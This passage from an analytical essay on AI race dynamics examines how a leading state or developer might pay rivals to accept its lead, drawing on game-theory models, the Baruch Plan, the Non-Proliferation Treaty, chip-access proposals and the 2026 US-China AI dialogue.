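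At a safety level of 0.5, the leader wins against either faction. At 0.8, it wins against the moderates, but the hostile faction would cut its own safety to just below 0.4 and overtake it. If the leader's own enmity is 0.5, its payoff from losing this way is about 0.2, so it does better at 0.8 than at 0.5 only if the hostile faction's chance of taking charge is below one half. This goes beyond the original model, but it suggests that a grant can make the leader less careful by helping the hostile faction take power in the excluded state, even if most people there are no more hostile than before.

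A privileged position may also benefit one faction at the expense of the rest. Suppose a more powerful model is worth 10 to the agency that would use it, but adds 30 to the expected losses from accidents, shared equally among ten agencies. The agency gains 7 after bearing its share of the losses, but the government as a whole loses 20. The agency will lobby for the model, and it may win if the other nine do not think a loss of 3 each is worth opposing it over.

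### When a single actor is a good enough assumption

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), Krasner objected that theories like Allison's let presidents avoid responsibility. A president chooses agency heads and decides whose advice to follow, so what looks like conflict between agencies may reflect the president's own priorities. This objection applies well to the Anthropic dispute, because Trump appointed both Hegseth and the commerce secretary and personally ordered agencies to stop using Claude. He might have wanted both to punish the company for its defiance and to profit from its success abroad.

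The response to that order is good evidence for central control. The district court found that the government's procurement agency and its personnel office suspended access to Anthropic's products on the day Trump posted the order. Within a week, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had also stopped using the products or started to remove them. Someone who modelled the US as a single actor would have predicted this response, but probably not that agencies would adopt Mythos by April.

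A single-actor model is therefore more reliable over days than over years. In a crisis, a few leaders make the main decisions and can monitor how subordinates carry them out, but their control is still incomplete. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. Kennedy decided not to retaliate immediately, but another president might have treated the attack as Khrushchev's decision.

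A model that treats a state or company as a single actor can predict its behavior correctly even when it is internally divided. If every faction in a government would slow down when the lead grew, for example, it would not matter which was in charge. The single-actor assumption most weakens arguments that depend on a promise lasting for years, including the promise that a secure leader will eventually use its lead for safety.

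Internal division can also make a state or company safer. Anthropic's refusal meant that the Pentagon could not use Claude however it liked without a public argument, and the district court made the government explain itself. The more parties that must agree, the less likely it is that they all will. This makes joint restraint fragile, but it also makes a dangerous action less likely when it requires several approvals. If three independent bodies must approve the release of a dangerous model, and each would approve it half the time, the release goes ahead in one case in eight.

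The danger therefore depends on what a member can do alone. A holder is safer if any of several people can stop a training run but nobody can start one without the others. Such a rule would also delay harmless work, and leaders would be tempted to suspend the rule if they believed a rival was about to overtake them.

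## Whether excluded parties can be paid to accept a privileged leader

A leader could try to end a race by promising its followers a share of the benefits if they give up building the most powerful AI themselves. It would also accept some check on its own conduct, such as foreign inspectors or a joint vote on how to use the system. The leader could then slow down without a rival overtaking it, and the followers could gain more than they would expect from a race they would probably lose. But the followers would have to stop racing at the start, while most of what the leader promises would come later.

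### The price of giving up

A follower gains by accepting the bargain if:

promised share × chance that the leader keeps its promise × value of the prize > expected gain from racing

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the follower has a 0.3 chance of winning it. The race has a 0.25 chance of ending in a disaster that destroys the prize, and taking part costs the follower 10. Racing is then worth 12.5:

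0.3 × (1 − 0.25) × 100 − 10 = 12.5

A follower that fully trusts the leader needs a promise of at least 12.5% of the prize to accept the leader's privileged position. If the follower thinks there is only a 50% chance that the leader will keep its promise, it needs a promise of at least 25%.

This assumes that a follower loses only its costs when the leader wins and shares nothing. If such a leader would also use its power to make the follower worse off by 20, the value of racing falls to 2, because the follower would probably lose. But a broken promise also becomes more harmful to the follower.

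| Chance that the leader keeps its promise | Share needed if a selfish leader does no further harm | Share needed if it makes the follower worse off by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% | 2% |
| 50% | 25% | 24% |
| 25% | 50% | 68% |
| 12.5% | 100% | No share is enough |

Fear of the leader therefore makes a credible offer cheaper and a very doubtful one more expensive.

The leader also has a limit on what it will pay. In the case without further harm, suppose the leader wins the race whenever the follower doesn't. If racing also costs the leader 10, its expected payoff from racing is 42.5. If the leader develops AI alone, the chance of disaster might fall to 0.1, which would make the project worth 80 to the leader before it pays the follower. The leader then gains from the bargain as long as it gives away less than about 42% of the prize. The follower needs about 14% if it fully trusts the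 leader, slightly more than before because a disaster could still destroy the prize. If its trust falls below one third, it needs more than the leader will pay.

Checks on the leader can be worth more to the follower than a larger share of the prize. If the follower thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader will keep its promise, the follower must be promised 46% of the prize, which is too much for a deal to be possible. If inspections raise that chance to 60%, a promise of 23% is enough.

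### Why sharing knowledge can work when money doesn't

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, argues that money is a poor way to pay a follower that is falling further behind, and proposes that the leader share knowledge instead. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use civil nuclear technology.

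In one model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for research. Research can produce a discovery, but it can also cause an accident that harms both states. Every discovery brings some ordinary benefit, and one of them will be transformative AI, though neither state knows in advance which one. The state that reaches it first gains in every later period, and the other loses.

Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state cheats, both go back to racing. While the bargain holds, the leader is sure to come first and no longer has to worry about the follower's accidents. The follower gets technology that the leader has already tested, without paying for the research.

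If the leader pays money instead, the gap grows, because only the leader is still making discoveries. Eventually the follower is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader can stop paying. The follower foresees this and plans to start racing before that point. The leader foresees that and plans to stop paying even earlier, so the deal can unravel back to the start. A single large payment also fails, because the follower can take the money and keep racing. Shifts in power can also lead to war in this way, by making promises hard to trust.

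Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the follower can always resume the race from the same distance behind. Regular payments can still work if discoveries are rare, and in some cases only payments work. Sharing works better when ordinary AI improves quickly but transformative AI is probably far off.

Giving the follower access to a model through the leader's own service seems closer to paying it money than to sharing knowledge with it. The follower can use the model, but its own researchers may fall behind, and the leader can cut off its access, as the US did to its allies in June. However, a follower that uses the service to copy the model, through distillation, also gains some ability to race.

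### When sharing backfires

A follower close behind has a good chance of winning, so it would rather race. A leader far ahead has little to fear, so it would rather keep its discoveries. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the follower refuses the bargain when it is one discovery behind, both states accept when it is two behind, and the leader refuses when the follower is three or more behind.

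In this example, if the leader shares one discovery too many with a follower two discoveries behind, the follower catches up enough to prefer racing. If a government gives the leader a privileged position that increases its lead from two discoveries to three, the leader loses its reason to share and both states race. In this case, the wide lead that Amodei wants would end the agreement that made slowing down safe.

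The middle range doesn't always exist. When ordinary AI brings little benefit, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without any payment. When accidents are very harmful, the leader may share even with a distant follower to stop it from causing them. When ordinary AI is extremely valuable, neither state will hold back at any distance. If losing the final race is a quarter as bad as in the first example, the leader has less to fear from a race, so it would refuse at any distance, even though the follower would always accept.

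Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can hold despite some secrecy. A follower might research in secret while it collects the leader's older discoveries, but it would have to pay for the research, and an accident would reveal the secret work. If the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share one on fixed dates. That arrangement is fragile because the follower can't tell a leader that has run out of discoveries through bad luck from one that is cheating.

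The model assumes that shared technology is safe once the leader has tested it, but a real follower could use it for cyber attacks or handle it carelessly. Even sharing safety knowledge can do harm, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe showed with a related model.

### The Baruch Plan

The US offered the world a bargain of this kind in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishing a violator. The US would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working.

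Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the reverse sequence, in which a treaty would first ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months, and a system of control would follow. At the end of December, the commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition kept it from taking effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

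Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, conclude from the plan that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence. The vote supports this, but the plan needed the agreement of the one follower that was building a bomb, and support from ten other countries could not replace that agreement.

The acceptance condition helps explain the refusal. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its programme while the US kept its bombs for an unspecified time. Even if the US later destroyed them, its scientists would still know how to make more. The US also did little to inspire trust that summer, testing two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July and ending nuclear cooperation even with Britain in August.

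Racing was also worth a lot to the Soviet Union. It had stolen American designs, so it had good reason to expect success, and a bomb would be valuable even though the US had built one first. In the earlier example, coming second was worth nothing. If coming second were worth 40 instead, the value of racing would rise from 12.5 to 33.5, and even a fully trusted leader would have to offer about a third of the prize.

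The plan might have failed even with a better order of steps. Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and he might have rejected any terms that let foreigners inspect Soviet territory.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) was openly unequal, yet most of the world accepted it. It gave lasting status as nuclear-weapon states to the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the US, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they were promised access to civil nuclear technology, and every member committed to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

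The excluded states had to bargain for these benefits. According to Stafford and Trager, the US and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 on a treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Other countries, including some that could have built a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between countries with and without them. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved it only after they had added the promises about civil technology.

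Stafford and Trager think the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits their middle range, because several countries were close enough to a bomb for the superpowers to make concessions, while most were far enough away to accept them. This is plausible, but the US also protected allies such as West Germany and Japan, which gave them another reason not to build their own weapons. Both still took more than five years to ratify the treaty after signing it.

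The treaty's check on the holders is weak because it sets no deadline for disarmament. Its original 25-year term gave the excluded states a chance to demand progress before renewing it, but in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, yet all five holders still have them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the excluded states some protection by letting any member leave with three months' notice. In Stafford and Trager's model, the bargain depends on the follower being able to resume racing in this way. But a member can also use this right to leave and build nuclear weapons. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

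### What the treaty caused

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine, although about 40 countries could build the weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five of the nine as nuclear-weapon states. The other four are North Korea and three countries that never joined the treaty: India, Pakistan and Israel. South Africa built several bombs but dismantled them before joining in 1991.

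Countries chose whether to join the treaty, so the low rate of weapons programmes among members partly reflects who signed. Governments that did not want a bomb gave up little by signing, and governments determined to build one could stay out. Kennedy's warning was a politician's guess, so it is also a poor measure of what would have happened without a treaty.

Scholars disagree about the payment too. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that most experts want some system to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but dispute whether the existing one has done more harm than good. Stafford and Trager cite several findings that point in different directions:

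- Kroenig, Fuhrmann, and Brown and Kaplow found evidence that countries which received civil nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons.
- Fuhrmann also found that countries in the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.
- Gibbons found that the prospect of civil technology persuaded some countries to join, especially after India's 1974 test led most suppliers to require membership of a non-proliferation agreement.
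- Swango argues that the US did not see the treaty as a trade, because it had not committed itself to helping members and was willing to help some countries outside.

The first three findings are compatible. Assistance can persuade a country to join and make it easier for that country to build a bomb later. The net effect depends on how many countries stay out of the race because of the offer and how many use the assistance to enter it.

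The treaty also did little to slow the states that already had nuclear weapons. The US and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads until the late 1980s, and their stockpiles shrank only as they negotiated separate agreements with each other. An arrangement that keeps new competitors out of a race can fail to slow the existing ones.

Ukraine shows what can happen to a country that gives up its leverage in return for a promise. In 1994 it agreed to hand over the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and the US, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine had never had full control of the weapons, so keeping them might not have protected it. But any state now considering a similar promise about AI knows that Russia broke this one.

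### Paying with chips

Access to advanced chips could reward countries for restraint in AI, as access to civil nuclear technology does for restraint in nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that each country regulate its own frontier developers and that an International AI Agency certify the rules and share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips.

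The US and its allies would also carry out frontier training runs together, in partnership with private companies. The joint project would start with a pilot, grow gradually and absorb the remaining projects. Belfield thinks it could be safer and more legitimate than a project led by a large technology company or a single state. For an ally, a place in the project would be a stronger inducement than a promise, because the ally would help run it and could object from inside if the US broke its word.

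Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Six to 59 manufacturers make each civil nuclear product whose export is restricted because it could also be used in a weapons programme, whereas only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. By Stafford and Trager's logic, chips have an advantage over money as payment, because a country that owns recent chips can threaten to return to the race. Chips lose value as better ones appear, so the supplier also keeps some influence.

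Chips are a weak incentive for a country that wants to make its own, as China's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200s showed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought in November that China's own chips were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Smaller countries that cannot hope to make advanced chips have more reason to accept them. So the agreement might work best on the countries least likely to race.

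China would also stay outside the allied project for a long time, because Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the final phase. Until then, China would face a larger and richer project and would have received nothing for accepting that project's lead. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would make much less sense if developers learned to train frontier models with fewer chips or across many sites.

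### A bargain between equals

Two countries could agree that whoever wins will compensate the other, without settling in advance who will lead. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, models when this might help. Two identical countries each choose between a careful and an accelerated path to AGI. The first to reach it gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c from the added danger. A careful country facing an accelerated one still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half.

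If both countries are careful, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that accelerates raises its chance by 0.5 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c. Both countries will accelerate if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both be careful. When c exceeds the gain from accelerating, careful development becomes stable, but only if each country expects the other to be careful too. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification.

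The paper doesn't study payments, but its formula shows what a payment would do. Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.3 and c is 10. The gain from accelerating is 16, so both countries race. Each unit that the winner promises to the loser lowers A by one and raises B by one.

| Promised payment to the loser | Gain from accelerating, before the cost of 10 | Confidence in the other's caution needed to be careful |
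|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | None is enough |
| 15 | 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 8 | 80% |
| 30 | 4 | 40% |
| 40 | 0 | None is needed |

A payment just large enough to remove the prisoner's dilemma achieves little, because each country must still be almost certain that the other will be cautious before acting cautiously itself. If the countries think there is only a 50% chance that the winner will pay, the promised amounts have to double.

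Evidence about danger can have the same effect as a payment. If both countries came to believe that c was 20 instead of 10, each would be careful without payment as long as it was at least 80% confident in the other.

Abraham and colleagues also study a race over many rounds. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, and both countries do better in the meantime when both are cautious than when both accelerate, the threat of permanent acceleration can keep them cautious. That threat is weaker when AGI seems imminent. The model leaves out companies and assumes both countries have the same payoffs and see the same risks, so it fits a deal between near equals better than an offer from a dominant leader.

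### The US–China dialogue

In late September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The US calls the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would provide.

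The arrangement treats the two countries as equals, since any limit on one also applies to the other. On 10 November, Bessent said he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

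Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. But no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so it will be hard to tell whether either side breaks it.

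None of this compensates China for accepting American leadership. The US tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and AsiaOne reports that Bessent still wanted American developers to keep their lead, as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new controls could test the improved relationship.

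The dialogue could still make a later bargain easier. If the governments test models in similar ways, they are more likely to agree on how dangerous the models are. A working incident channel would also give each government some evidence of whether the other tells the truth. In the RAND model, these are changes in c and in confidence, and neither requires China to accept second place. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December.

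### How AI differs from nuclear material

Inspectors can weigh uranium, and physics sets a minimum amount for a bomb. They could similarly count AI chips. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late reply suggests that a chip may be busy with an unreported training run, without revealing what it is computing. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If that number halved every eight months, it would fall to an eighth within two years, so a fixed limit would soon allow the training runs it was meant to prevent.

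A reactor is expensive to build, but a leader can copy a model's weights at almost no cost, so it could share them generously. However, it cannot take the weights back if the follower breaks the agreement, and the follower may pass them on. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. For China, that date would have to be recent, because its own models are less than a year behind and year-old ones would be worth almost nothing to it.

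Private ownership makes the promise harder to keep. Companies own the most capable AI models, whereas governments owned the bombs that the NPT covered. A US president who promised China a quarter of the profits from American AI would need those companies to agree or Congress to tax them, and a later Congress could repeal the tax. Companies could promise part of their profits directly, as under a windfall clause, but they cannot promise how their government will use AI in a war. A payment to Beijing also would not compensate DeepSeek or Alibaba for giving up frontier development unless Beijing passed it on, and some factions in China might oppose the deal anyway.

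Countries could also give up nuclear weapons without giving up nuclear power. With AI, the same model may write software for customers and find security flaws for an attacker, so a follower that stops frontier development also gives up a profitable industry. In Stafford and Trager's model, no gap between leader and follower allows a bargain once ordinary AI is valuable enough. The follower would give up less under a narrower promise. For example, it might keep developing commercial models but agree not to let AI systems run most of its AI research. Inspectors would then have to check how a developer uses its computers as well as how many it has.
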